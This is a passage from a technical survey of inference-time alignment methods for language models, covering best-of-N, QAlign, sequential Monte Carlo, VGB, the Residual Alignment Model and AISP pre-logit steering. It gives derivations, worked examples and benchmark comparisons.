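| One of four, picked by weight | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
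| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

With more samples, picking by weight approaches the target, while best-of-100 returns C 99% of the time. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) describes best-of-N as sampling from a tilted distribution whose β falls as N grows. For normally distributed rewards, its approximation gives β ≈ 0.73σ at N = 10 and 0.32σ at N = 1,000. More computation therefore makes best-of-N favor high-reward responses more strongly, which is dangerous if the reward is wrong, as a later section explains.

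Their own method, QAlign, replaces independent draws with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response is a modification of the previous one. The chain starts from a complete response y. At every step, the sampler picks a random position in y, keeps the text before it, and has the base model write a new ending. The result y′ replaces y with probability

min(1, exp((r(x, y′) − r(x, y))/β) × |y| / |y′|)

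where |y| is the length in tokens. Otherwise y stays. Apart from the length ratio, this is the acceptance rule of CARDS with the current response's score as the threshold. The length ratio corrects for the fact that any given position is less likely to be picked in a longer response. The base model's probabilities cancel, since the base model also wrote the new ending, so QAlign can run on a commercial service that continues a given text but reveals no logits.

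If the chain runs long enough, its responses follow p_β. Unlike independent sampling, the chain can keep a promising beginning and try several endings. But successive responses overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of independent ones. The opening words also change only when the random position falls near the start. The steps of one chain must run one after another, whereas best-of-N can generate all its responses in parallel.

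To get a single answer from the chain, Faria and Smith take a majority vote over the final answers. For open-ended tasks, they choose the response that shares the most words, on average, with the others. They tested this on the 2024 model Tülu 3 8B as it was before preference training, with 1,024 responses per question and β = 0.5. The weighted vote in the table uses independent responses weighted by w_i. The last column shows a majority vote over responses from the version the model's developers trained with DPO.

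| Test | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

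QAlign has the best average, but its lead over the DPO model comes from competition mathematics (MATH500) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The DPO model is slightly ahead on the other three tests. Much of QAlign's lead over best-of-N comes from voting, since a plain majority vote, which doesn't use the reward model, also beats best-of-N by almost nine points. The weighted vote is a more informative comparison because it and QAlign both use voting and target the same tilted distribution. QAlign's lead over it on all five tests suggests that the chain approximates that distribution better.

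In a second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model trained for school mathematics, best-of-N outperformed QAlign for a while, but its error rate rose again as the number of samples grew towards 4,096, while QAlign's kept falling.

### How close best-of-N comes to the best trade-off

Best-of-N looks much better when the measure is expected reward for a given divergence from the base model. If no two responses tie, its divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. For normally distributed rewards, the greatest possible gain in expected reward at a divergence of KL is σ√(2 × KL), which allows a direct comparison:

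| N | KL divergence | Gain from best-of-N | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54σ | 1.68σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

Best-of-N gets 92–94% of the possible gain in every row. It gets all of the gain when it equals a tilted distribution exactly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* shows that, with N ≥ 2 and no ties, this happens if and only if the rewards have a maximum b and the probability of a reward of at most l is exp((l − b) / (β(N − 1))). For long responses, the paper assumes that each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and that the reward is a sum of local terms. It then proves that if N grows exponentially with length, the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution, divided by the length, goes to zero. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than the length.

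The experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, in which best-of-N almost reached the limit and PPO and GRPO did not, used values of N up to 10,000. To estimate the limit, they rewrite the greatest possible gain as a covariance under the base model. With N samples, their estimate reduces to

w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N − (r₁ + … + r_N)/N

which is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. The estimate therefore inherits the weakness of importance weights. As β approaches zero, the estimated gain can only approach the highest reward in the sample minus the average, and the estimated divergence approaches log N (9.2 for 10,000 samples), whatever the true values are. Best-of-10,000 ends up in nearly the same place, so the agreement at the strong-steering end of their curve is partly built in. The agreement at moderate divergences is better evidence. Both tasks used models of 1 and 7 billion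 parameters and scored the output with the same reward model that selected it.

A good trade-off can still require a lot of compute. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so reaching a divergence of 20 would take over a billion responses. Reaching larger divergences with a reasonable amount of compute requires dropping bad responses before they are finished.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

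Sequential Monte Carlo applies importance weights to a set of unfinished responses. Let U(s) be an estimate of exp(V(s)/β), where V(s) is the prefix value, and let U equal exp(r/β) for a finished response. Starting from N empty responses with equal weights, the sampler repeats three steps:

1. The base model extends each partial response s by a token or a block of tokens, giving s′.
2. The sampler multiplies the weight of each partial response by U(s′)/U(s).
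3. If the effective sample size has fallen below a chosen threshold, the sampler draws N partial responses from the set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then makes the weights equal again.

Resampling copies promising beginnings and drops poor ones, so later computation goes to text that is more likely to end well. Multiplying the factors in step 2 cancels every intermediate U and leaves exp(r/β) times a constant. So with enough partial responses, errors in the intermediate estimates do not change the final distribution, but with only a few, resampling may drop an underrated beginning before its value becomes clear.

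The method also corrects GenARM's rule in the two-token A/B example. When something other than the base model proposes the tokens, the weights must account for the difference. For tokens drawn by GenARM's rule at β = 1, each weight is multiplied by the sum of p × g over all possible next tokens, which GenARM computes to normalise and then discards. For the second token, this sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after A and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 after B. Of 1,000 partial responses, about 500 start with A and 500 with B. Their total weights are 90 and 250, so resampling gives A its correct share of 90/340, or 26%.

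In that example, the second token is also the last, so the sum covers the rest of the response. In a longer response, it would cover only the next token. *ETS*, a 2026 method by Li, Zhang and colleagues, accounts for the whole remaining response by estimating exp(V(s)/β) directly. It builds a single response in I steps. At each step, the base model proposes M continuations and completes each of them K times, and the sampler picks a continuation with probability proportional to its average exp(r/β). If each average is within ε of its true value, the distance from the tilted distribution grows at most in proportion to I/√M + Iε, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller model can write the completions to save time, with importance weights correcting for the difference between the two models. With one step and β close to zero, *ETS* becomes best-of-N.

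Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, look ahead only where it seems most useful. Their sampler maintains 16 partial responses and normally weights them by their current scores. After resampling, it proposes a new final block for each low-scoring duplicate. It then accepts or rejects the change in a step similar to QAlign's, based partly on two short continuations of each version. The table gives per cent accuracy on MATH500, where the sampler's scores came from a reward model that judges partial solutions.

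| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 49.6 | 36.2 |
| Best-of-N | 65.0 | 68.4 | 42.0 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, current scores only | 71.0 | 75.6 | 51.6 |
| With lookahead and revised duplicates | 79.0 | 78.2 | 60.4 |
| Training with GRPO | 74.0 | 78.5 | 49.2 |

The full method beats the simpler version on all three models, which date from 2024, and beats GRPO on two. The comparison does not separate the effect of lookahead from that of revising duplicates. The target also differs from p_β, because the sampler draws from the base model at a temperature of 0.25. A low temperature helps by itself, and raised Qwen2.5-7B to 62.8%.

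On the programming test HumanEval, the full method raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.9% to 87.8%, compared with 78.7% for the simpler version. The reward came partly from running unit tests, which is also how HumanEval measures success. The gain therefore shows how well the method searches when it can check its answers, not how well it works with a learned reward. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also compared methods at equal numbers of generated tokens on 82 of the problems. Best-of-N levelled off at 73%, while the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. But best-of-N ranked its responses by the base model's probability, without using the test results, so the comparison gives little evidence of how best-of-N would perform with a reward.

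### How accurate the prefix values must be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask when approximate prefix values are accurate enough to make sequential Monte Carlo worthwhile. For exact values V, exp(V(s)/β) at each prefix s equals the base model's average of exp(V(sv)/β) over the next step v. The Bellman error ε measures how far an estimate U of exp(V/β) departs from this rule, with U(s) and the average of U(sv) differing by a factor of at most 1 + ε for every prefix.

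For a response of T steps, where a step may be a token or a sentence, they prove that any sampler needs computation on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) in the worst case. If we know only that U changes by a factor of at most L per step, the bound is L^(2T/3). A Bellman error ε of about 1/T or less removes the exponential growth, since (1 + 1/T)^T never exceeds 2.72. Over 100 steps, the worst-case factor is about 2 for ε = 0.01, more than 500 for ε = 0.1, and more than 500 billion for ε = 0.5. Stronger steering (a smaller β) makes the requirement stricter, because an ε of 0.01 allows an inconsistency of only about 0.01β in the prefix value, or 0.001 reward points at β = 0.1.

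Zhu and Lu also prove that sequential Monte Carlo can meet the target with

N ≥ L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

partial responses, where δ is the permitted distance from the tilted distribution (total variation distance, from 0 to 1). When ε is of order 1/T, this grows only linearly with T. But with L = 2, T = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, it comes to nearly 12 million, while Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used 16. The theorem explains how the difficulty grows with length and error, but it gives no practical guide to choosing N.

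Using a single partial response is the same as ordinary tokenwise reweighting. The distance from the target is then at most 2Tε, and extra computation does not reduce it. Adding an accept-or-reject step for whole responses, as in QAlign, removes this limit. The number of proposals then grows with log(1/δ), whereas the number of partial responses in sequential Monte Carlo grows with 1/δ. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes about three times as many proposals with the accept-or-reject step, and a hundred times as many partial responses with sequential Monte Carlo.

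### Backtracking when prefix values are wrong

VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, repairs errors by deleting text. It stays at the current prefix s with probability ½. Otherwise it deletes the last token with probability proportional to U(s), or adds a token v with probability proportional to p(v | x, s) × U(sv).

If the values are exact, the deletion weight U(s) equals the sum of the weights for all additions, so the sampler moves backwards as often as forwards. If a token was a mistake, the values of its continuations are low compared with U(s), and deletion becomes more likely. For example, when the continuations average a third of U(s), three in four moves are deletions. The rule also balances the moves in both directions along each branch, so the sampler visits an overestimated prefix more often, but this does not distort the relative probabilities of the finished responses.

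The walk is slow because it moves forwards and backwards equally often, so it needs about H² moves to cover a distance of H. A response of 100 blocks therefore takes on the order of 10,000 moves instead of 100. The published guarantee requires about H³ moves, because the walk often stops before the end and has to start again, but Rohatgi and colleagues describe a modification that reduces this to H². If the errors in the prefix values are small only on average, instead of bounded at every prefix, they prove a weaker result, that the sampler rarely gives a typical target response far too little probability.

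The experiments were small. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a simple Python function, and only valid ones counted. Compared with tokenwise sampling from the same learned values, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70, but the share of distinct test cases was almost the same (37.4% against 37.0%). The implementation stopped as soon as it reached a complete response, which saves time but can bias the distribution. On most tasks VGB needed more computation than the alternative, but it found correct responses faster on an artificial task in which the values at many positions were very hard to learn but later positions revealed earlier mistakes.

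### Weighting candidate tokens: the Residual Alignment Model

Importance weights can also apply to candidates for a single token. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) presents the Residual Alignment Model, which combines a large base model with a small language model called the aligner. The target is the product of their probabilities for a whole response, as in GenARM at β = 1. At each step, the base model samples several candidates from its most probable tokens. The sampler weights each candidate by the aligner's probability and picks one in proportion to the weights. With many candidates, this is GenARM's rule with the least likely tokens removed.

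Normalising at every token can give a different distribution from normalising over whole responses. In the A/B example, A has a probability of 50% with the first method and 26% with the second. This is a counterexample to the paper's Proposition 2.1, according to which the two distributions are the same.

Training raises the aligner's log probability for preferred responses and lowers it for rejected ones, with the rejected term scaled by a small factor α. For tasks without preference labels, the base model's own responses replace the rejected ones. Values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1 gave similar results. At the low end of this range, the aligner is almost an ordinary small model fine-tuned on good responses, whereas an importance weight should be the ratio of the target's probability to the base model's. Part of any improvement may also come from sharpening, as with GenARM.

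A 1-billion-parameter aligner was tested with Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers with the dataset's preferred responses, and the table gives length-controlled win rates.

| System | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8B model | 58.6% | 65.3% |
| With the aligner | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| 8B model trained with DPO | 68.0% | 73.1% |
| With the aligner | 72.2% | 79.9% |

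The aligner raised the scores in every row, and it did the same for Qwen2.5 14B, but with 300 prompts a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. The fine-tuned model with the aligner still scored about seven points below the DPO model without it, so the aligner did not replace training the large model. The largest gains came from adding the aligner to a model already trained with DPO.

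## Importance-weighted perturbation of hidden states: AISP

The methods in the previous section weight texts that the base model generates. Adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP) also uses the weights to change what the model generates next. It adds random noise to the model's hidden vectors, generates a batch of responses, and centres the next batch of noise on the noise that led to high rewards.

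Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) fully describe the method in *Test-Time Alignment of LLMs via Sampling-Based Optimal Control in pre-logit space*, which they first posted in October 2025 under a different title. A short version for the NeurIPS conference has a third title, *Inference-time alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*.

AISP adds the noise to the pre-logit, the vector from which the model's last layer computes its logits. For Llama 3 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. If z_t is the pre-logit at position t, the logits are Wz_t + b, where W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a vector to z_t therefore changes all the logits and favours tokens whose rows point in a similar direction to that vector. AISP needs access to the model's hidden states, but it works with an ordinary reward model that scores finished responses, and it trains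 nothing in advance.

### From driving to decoding

AISP adapts path integral control, a way of controlling machines by random trial. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used it to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. The controller keeps a plan of steering and throttle commands for the next few seconds. It adds noise to the plan to make about 1,200 variants, simulates where each would take the car, and scores them. The new plan is an average of the variants, with exponentially more weight on those with better scores. The controller repeats this 40 times a second.

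The procedure uses no derivatives, so it can handle costs that jump, as when a slightly wider turn hits a barrier. Text has the same feature, since a tiny change in a pre-logit can switch the next word and, with it, the rest of the response. In AISP, noise vectors take the place of commands, generating a response takes the place of simulating a drive, and the reward is the negative of the cost. Each round has four steps:

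1. Draw n noise sequences, each with one vector v_t for every position t. The vectors follow a normal distribution with mean û_t and variance σ² in every direction. All the means start at zero.
2. Generate one response from each sequence, adding v_t to the pre-logit at position t and taking the token with the highest logit.
3. Score the finished responses with the reward model.
4. Give each sequence a weight that depends on its reward, and make the weighted average of the sequences the new mean.

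After the last round, AISP returns the highest-scoring response from any round. Once the noise is drawn, AISP chooses tokens without randomness, so each noise sequence determines its response. Kanai and colleagues found that also drawing tokens at random made the results worse, probably because the reward of a noise sequence then depends partly on chance.

### The best noise distribution and its mean

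Write V for a whole noise sequence, y(V) for the response it produces, and p₀(V) for the noise distribution with mean zero. AISP starts from the usual objective of reward minus divergence, but measures the divergence between noise distributions. For two normal distributions with the same variance, it has a simple form, and the objective is to choose the means u_t that maximise

E[r(x, y(V))] − β × Σ ‖u_t‖² / (2σ²), summing over positions t

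If the noise could follow any distribution, the algebra from the opening section would apply without change. The best distribution would be

q\*(V) = p₀(V) exp(r(x, y(V))/β) / Z

The reward depends on the noise only through the response, so adding up q\* over all the noise that leads to a given response gives that response's probability under p₀, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z. The result is a tilted version of the noisy decoding distribution, not of the base model's own sampling distribution. These two distributions would be the same if every logit received independent Gumbel noise, but they differ here because normal noise in the pre-logit causes correlated changes in the logits.

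AISP cannot draw from q\* directly. It looks for the normal distribution with the same variance σ² that comes closest to q\*, by minimising KL(q\* ‖ q_u), where q_u has means u_t. Only one part of this divergence depends on the means:

E_q\*[ Σ ‖v_t − u_t‖² ] / (2σ²)

The average squared distance to a point is smallest when the point is the mean, so the solution is

u_t = E_q\*[v_t]

Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q_u ‖ q\*), would be equivalent to optimising the original objective. Williams and colleagues chose the direction above because it gives a closed formula, whereas the opposite direction requires gradient steps whose size is hard to tune on a moving car. The two directions can give different means, so even perfect sampling would not guarantee the best mean for the original objective.

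Importance sampling estimates E_q\*[v_t] from noise drawn around the current mean û. The weight of a sequence is q\*(V)/q_û(V), which is proportional to exp(r/β) multiplied by p₀(V)/q_û(V). For one position, the second factor is

exp(−‖v‖²/(2σ²)) / exp(−‖v − û‖²/(2σ²)) = exp(−û·v/σ² + ‖û‖²/(2σ²))

The last term is the same for every sequence and cancels when the weights are normalised. This leaves

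w_i ∝ exp( r_i/β − Σ û_t·v_t,i / σ² ), summing over positions t

The second term in the exponent, the correction term, lowers the weight of noise that points in the same direction as the current mean û, because sampling around û makes such noise more common than under p₀.

### Two rounds worked by hand

Suppose that the noise is a single number, σ = 1 and β = 0.5. The starting mean is zero, so the correction term vanishes in the first round. Four draws give the following:

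| Noise | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.10 |

The new mean is the sum of each weight times its noise, which comes to 0.86. In the second round, the draws scatter around 0.86, and each multiplier gains a factor of exp(−0.86v):

| Noise | Reward | Weight without correction | Weight with correction |
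|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| **New mean** | | **0.87** | **0.75** |

The draws 0.6 and 1.1 have the same reward, but the correction gives more weight to the one nearer to zero. To see which mean is right, suppose that the reward is 0 for negative noise, 1 between 0 and 0.5, 2 between 0.5 and 1.2, and 1 above that, which fits all eight draws. The exact value of E_q\*[v] is then 0.75. The corrected update from four draws is this close by luck, but with many draws it would converge to 0.75, while the uncorrected one would converge to about 0.98.

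### Why AISP almost removes the correction

In practice, AISP uses only a tiny fraction of the correction. Williams and colleagues introduced a relaxation parameter α, between 0 and 1, to separate two effects of β. Lowering β concentrates the weights on the best runs, and it also makes large departures from the starting point cheaper. To control the second effect independently, they replace the zero-mean starting distribution with one centred on αû. Repeating the calculation above gives

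w_i ∝ exp( r_i/β − (1 − α) × Σ û_t·v_t,i / σ² )

Setting α = 0 gives the original formula, while α = 1 removes the correction, so that each round penalises only the distance from the previous round's mean. Kanai and colleagues chose α from the range 0.99 to 0.99999 by testing on ten training prompts. The main experiments used values of 0.999 or higher, which scale the correction down by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

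The number of dimensions explains why such extreme values work best. For Llama 3 8B and a response of 128 tokens, a noise sequence contains 524,288 numbers. At σ² = 0.5, its Euclidean length is about 512. Suppose one run received all the weight in the first round, so that û also has length 512. In the second round, the full correction to the exponent would typically differ between runs by 512/σ ≈ 724, while a reward difference of 3 points at β = 0.3 would change the exponent by only 10. The rewards would hardly matter, and the weight would go to whichever run's noise happened to point back towards zero. At α = 0.9999, the correction typically differs between runs by only 0.07.

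The rule of thumb from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. The divergence between two such noise distributions is 512²/(2 × 0.5), or about 262,000, so an accurate importance-weighted average would need roughly exp(262,000) runs. Each round has 32, which is far too few to estimate the mean of q\*.

With α close to 1, AISP is better described as a search that keeps moving towards higher rewards. If the reward rises linearly with the noise, with slope a, the exact mean of q\* is aσ²/β, and the fully corrected update would stay at that mean. The relaxed update sets the new mean to α times the old mean, plus aσ²/β. With accurate averages and α = 0.9999, 32 rounds move the mean almost 32 times as far, as if β had been divided by 32. The number of rounds therefore also controls steering strength. In the one-dimensional example, the drift stops at 0.98 only because the reward falls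 again beyond 1.2.

### Best-of-N as a limiting case

As β approaches zero, the highest-scoring run receives all the weight. After a single round, the new mean is that run's noise sequence, and generating with exactly this noise reproduces the winning response. One round of AISP in this limit is therefore best-of-N over noisy responses, as Kanai and colleagues state in Theorem 3.3.

The theorem suggests a useful control, running best-of-N on responses generated with zero-mean pre-logit noise and no updates, to test whether the noise alone produces good candidates. In the main experiments, this control scored higher than best-of-N with ordinary sampling in 7 of 12 settings and lower in 5, so pre-logit noise seems to be about as good a source of varied responses as ordinary sampling.

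This supports using normal noise better than the paper's theoretical argument does. Kanai and colleagues observe that if the pre-logits preceding any given token were normally distributed, with the same covariance for every token, Bayes' rule would produce exactly the softmax layer that language models use. But other distributions lead to the same layer, and the argument concerns how pre-logits vary across contexts, whereas AISP adds its noise in one context, where the model's pre-logit is a single fixed vector.

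When β is very small, later rounds explore around the single highest-reward run, including the noise in its sequence that was unrelated to its reward. A larger β averages several good runs, which cancels much of their unrelated noise and keeps what they have in common. This fits the tuning experiments, in which each round's average reward hardly rose at the smallest β and rose faster at larger values. Too little noise (a small σ) made the search stall early, and σ worked best at around 0.5.

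### Rewards and win rates

The main experiments used 1,000 test prompts each from HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit questions and replies. The base models were Llama 3 8B (2024), Vicuna 7B (2023) and Gemma 3 4B (2025), all small by present standards. Responses had at most 128 tokens. AISP generated 32 responses in each of 32 rounds, and best-of-1024 generated the same total by ordinary sampling.

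Two reward models guided the search, UltraRM with 13 billion parameters and Eurus with 7 billion. Their scores have very different scales, so the chosen β was 0.3 to 0.7 with UltraRM but 60 to 480 with Eurus. UltraRM gave the final scores even when Eurus had guided the search. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred AISP's response to that of best-of-1024, counting each tie as half a win.

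| Dataset | Base model | Search guided by | Best-of-1024 | AISP | GPT-4 preference for AISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Llama 3 8B | UltraRM | −2.38 | −1.39 | 55% |
| SHP | Vicuna 7B | UltraRM | −1.78 | −1.46 | 50% |
| SHP | Gemma 3 4B | UltraRM | −3.43 | −2.39 | 56% |
| SHP | Llama 3 8B | Eurus | −6.42 | −6.17 | 51% |
| SHP | Vicuna 7B | Eurus | −3.83 | −3.72 | 54% |
| SHP | Gemma 3 4B | Eurus | −6.45 | −5.78 | 57% |
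| HH-RLHF | Llama 3 8B | UltraRM | −2.62 | −2.45 | 50% |
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna 7B | UltraRM | −3.08 | −2.86 | 50% |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma 3 4B | UltraRM | −2.60 | −2.18 | 54% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3 8B | Eurus | −5.02 | −4.96 | 51% |
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna 7B | Eurus | −3.71 | −3.65 | 50% |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma 3 4B | Eurus | −4.82 | −4.80 | 53% |

AISP had the highest average reward in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was Llama with Eurus on HH-RLHF, where best-of-1024 with noisy responses scored −4.91. AISP also beat ARGS and RE-Control, which trains a value function to choose the shift, by wide margins. However, those two methods build a single response, while AISP picks the best of 1,024.

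Kanai and colleagues report an improvement over best-of-1024 of up to about 40%. This figure comes from the first row, where the score rises by 0.99 from −2.38. The percentage is arbitrary because reward scores have no meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every score would reduce it to 13%.

If UltraRM's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a uniform lead of 0.99 points would predict that people prefer AISP's response 73% of the time. In the setting where that difference was measured, GPT-4 preferred AISP's response in 51% of comparisons and the other response in 42%, which gives AISP 55% if ties count as half.

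Part of the gap probably arises because UltraRM both guided the search and scored the result. AISP's average lead over best-of-1024 fell from 0.53 to 0.20 points when Eurus guided the search instead and UltraRM still scored the result. Eurus may be a weaker guide for these tasks, but the same drop would also be expected if some of the gain came from fitting UltraRM's particular errors.

GPT-4's preference for AISP averages 52.5% over the 12 settings. Each setting used 100 pairs of responses and averaged three trials, so a lead of a few points in any single setting could be due to chance. The judging prompt also always showed AISP's response first. It included an instruction to ignore the order, but language models used as judges often favour one position, and a small bias could produce the whole average lead. Judging each pair in both orders would have shown whether it did.

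With 16 rounds instead of 32, AISP beat best-of-512 in seven settings, tied in two and lost in three. More rounds help because, in the reward curves, AISP trailed best-of-N in the early rounds, when its mean had barely moved, and overtook it later. The average reward within each round also rose, so the updates improved the batch as a whole and not only its best member.

AISP was ahead on several other tests with Llama 3 8B, mostly by small margins. It solved 67.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 66.0% for best-of-1024. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it solved 41.4% against 34.1%, a difference of 12 problems. When the response limit was raised from 128 tokens to 1,024, it solved 43.9% against 39.0%.

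### An independent test

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, tested AISP as a baseline for MISVO, their own method of choosing the shift. They used four base models and a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 0.6 billion parameters, on 500 SHP prompts. The two smaller models generated 256 responses per prompt, and the two larger ones 1,024. For coding, they used 120 problems from the MBPP+ benchmark, and the reward was the share of unit tests a program passed. For the coding task, the table gives the better of AISP's results from two values of β.

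| Base model | SHP reward, best-of-N | SHP reward, AISP | Tests passed, best-of-N | Tests passed, AISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 73.3% | 70.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | not tested | not tested |

On SHP, AISP beat best-of-N with every model, which confirms that it raises the score of a learned reward model. On code, it was behind with two models and ahead by only 0.3 points with the third. One possible reason is that test results give the updates little information. If all the programs in a round pass the same share of the tests, their rewards are equal, and the new mean is an unweighted average of random noise, apart from the small correction term. Best-of-N is unaffected because it always samples from the unperturbed model. The experiments also used the same values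 of σ² and α for all models, so more careful tuning might have helped AISP.

The average reward within each round also differed from the curves in the original paper, declining in later rounds with LFM2.5 on SHP. Entesari and colleagues call this consistent with oversteering, in which the shift pushes the hidden vectors so far that the text gets worse, but they note that the decline alone does not identify the cause. The answer AISP returns can still improve during such a decline, because it is the best response from all rounds so far.

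### How far the text moves

The penalty in AISP's objective limits the size of the noise shift, which is a poor guide to how much the text changes. For example, a shift might raise one token's logit by 0.2 and lower another's by 0.2. If each token had a probability of 50% before the shift, the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions is about 0.02. If the probabilities were 99.9% and 0.1%, the divergence is about 0.00008, or 250 times smaller. A shift that raises all logits equally has no effect on the distribution. AISP's penalty is the same for all shifts of equal size, regardless of their effect.

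The divergence between noise distributions sets an upper limit on the divergence between the responses they produce, since processing noise into text cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. But the limit is far too loose to be useful. On 100 SHP prompts with LFM2.5, Entesari and colleagues measured an average final shift of length 2,632, which corresponds to a noise divergence of 6.9 million at σ² = 0.5. They estimated the change in the text as 304 by adding up the divergences between the next-token distributions with and without the shift, over responses that the base model had written.

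Most of the shift's length may be accumulated noise. With 2,048 entries per pre-logit and 512 positions, one noise sequence has a length of about 724, and the sum of 16 independent ones has a length of about 2,900. The shift's final length after 16 rounds, 2,632, is close to that sum. AISP would produce a shift of about this length even with random rewards if one run took nearly all the weight in every round.

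Kanai and colleagues measured how much the text changed under several settings, using Llama 3 8B with UltraRM on 100 SHP prompts. They sampled text with the final shift and estimated its KL divergence from the base model.

| β | α | KL divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 140.9 | −2.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.9999 | 90.6 | −2.13 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 19.3 | −2.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 18.9 | −2.75 |
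| 10 | 0.99 | 3.0 | −3.37 |

The second row has the settings used for this model and dataset in the main experiment. Raising β to 1 gave the same reward with about a fifth of the divergence, but the paper tuned β only up to 0.7 and only for reward. Strengthening the correction by lowering α to 0.99 reduced the divergence by a similar amount but also lowered the reward by 0.62 points, so raising β seems to be the better way to stay near the base model.

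Kanai and colleagues conclude that AISP offers a good trade-off because it achieved a higher reward than ARGS at a lower divergence. They omit best-of-N from the comparison because it has no next-token distribution for them to measure. However, by the formula log N − (N − 1)/N from the previous section, best-of-1024 has a divergence of no more than 5.9 from the distribution it samples, compared with 90.6 for AISP's main setting. The figures are not fully comparable, since AISP returns the best of its noisy responses rather than a fresh sample with the final shift. Even so, the gap suggests that AISP's extra reward comes with a much larger departure from the base model, which makes errors in the reward model more dangerous.

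### One shift per position

The car in the original application executes only the first command of its plan, observes where it is, and plans again. Kanai and colleagues dropped this step-by-step replanning because fixing the first tokens made the responses less varied. AISP instead plans the shifts for all positions at once, so the shift for position 20 is the same whatever the first 19 tokens are.

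This can make shifts from good runs useless when averaged. If one good response begins "Sure, here is how" and another "Here is how", the same words fall at different positions, and averaging the noise combines shifts that served different purposes. If the noise had an independent 10% chance of changing the token at each position, two runs would diverge after about five tokens on average, and most of each noise sequence would apply to text that the other run does not share.

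A small example, derived from the definitions, shows a limit of fixed shifts. The first token is A or B, the second is c or d, and all four responses are equally likely. The responses A c and B d earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0. At β = 0.5, the tilted distribution gives the two good responses a combined probability of 88% by making the second token depend on the first. A fixed shift at the second position favours the same token whether the first is A or B. Favouring A and c together raises the expected reward, but the divergence penalty cancels the gain, so no set of fixed shifts improves on the base model's objective. By symmetry, the exact mean of q\* is zero. With the correction almost removed, the update would move by chance towards either A c or B d, and later rounds would rarely produce the other. Entesari and colleagues point out that, more generally, one shift per position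 usually cannot produce the tilted distribution.

Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that AISP becomes less efficient when q\* is far from a normal distribution, as it is here, and that independent noise at each position does not capture how the positions depend on one another. They mention extensions of path integral control for both cases but do not test them. The driving controller also draws less than 1% of its variants around zero instead of around the current plan, so that it can start afresh when the plan has gone wrong. AISP's published algorithm does not include this safeguard.

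## Other ways to choose the perturbation

AISP finds its shifts by weighting random noise. Several other methods also keep the base model's weights fixed and perturb its computation or its text, but choose the perturbation differently. RE-Control trains a small network to predict the reward and follows the network's gradient, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. MISVO, by Entesari and colleagues, searches for the same kind of shift as AISP but uses token probabilities instead of noise. SEA and GGRO use gradients of the reward model itself.

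| Method | What it perturbs | What guides it | Training beforehand | Differentiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISP | Pre-logits, one shift per position | Rewards of noisy responses | None | Not needed |
| MISVO | Pre-logits, one shift per position | Rewards and token probabilities of sampled responses | None | Not needed |
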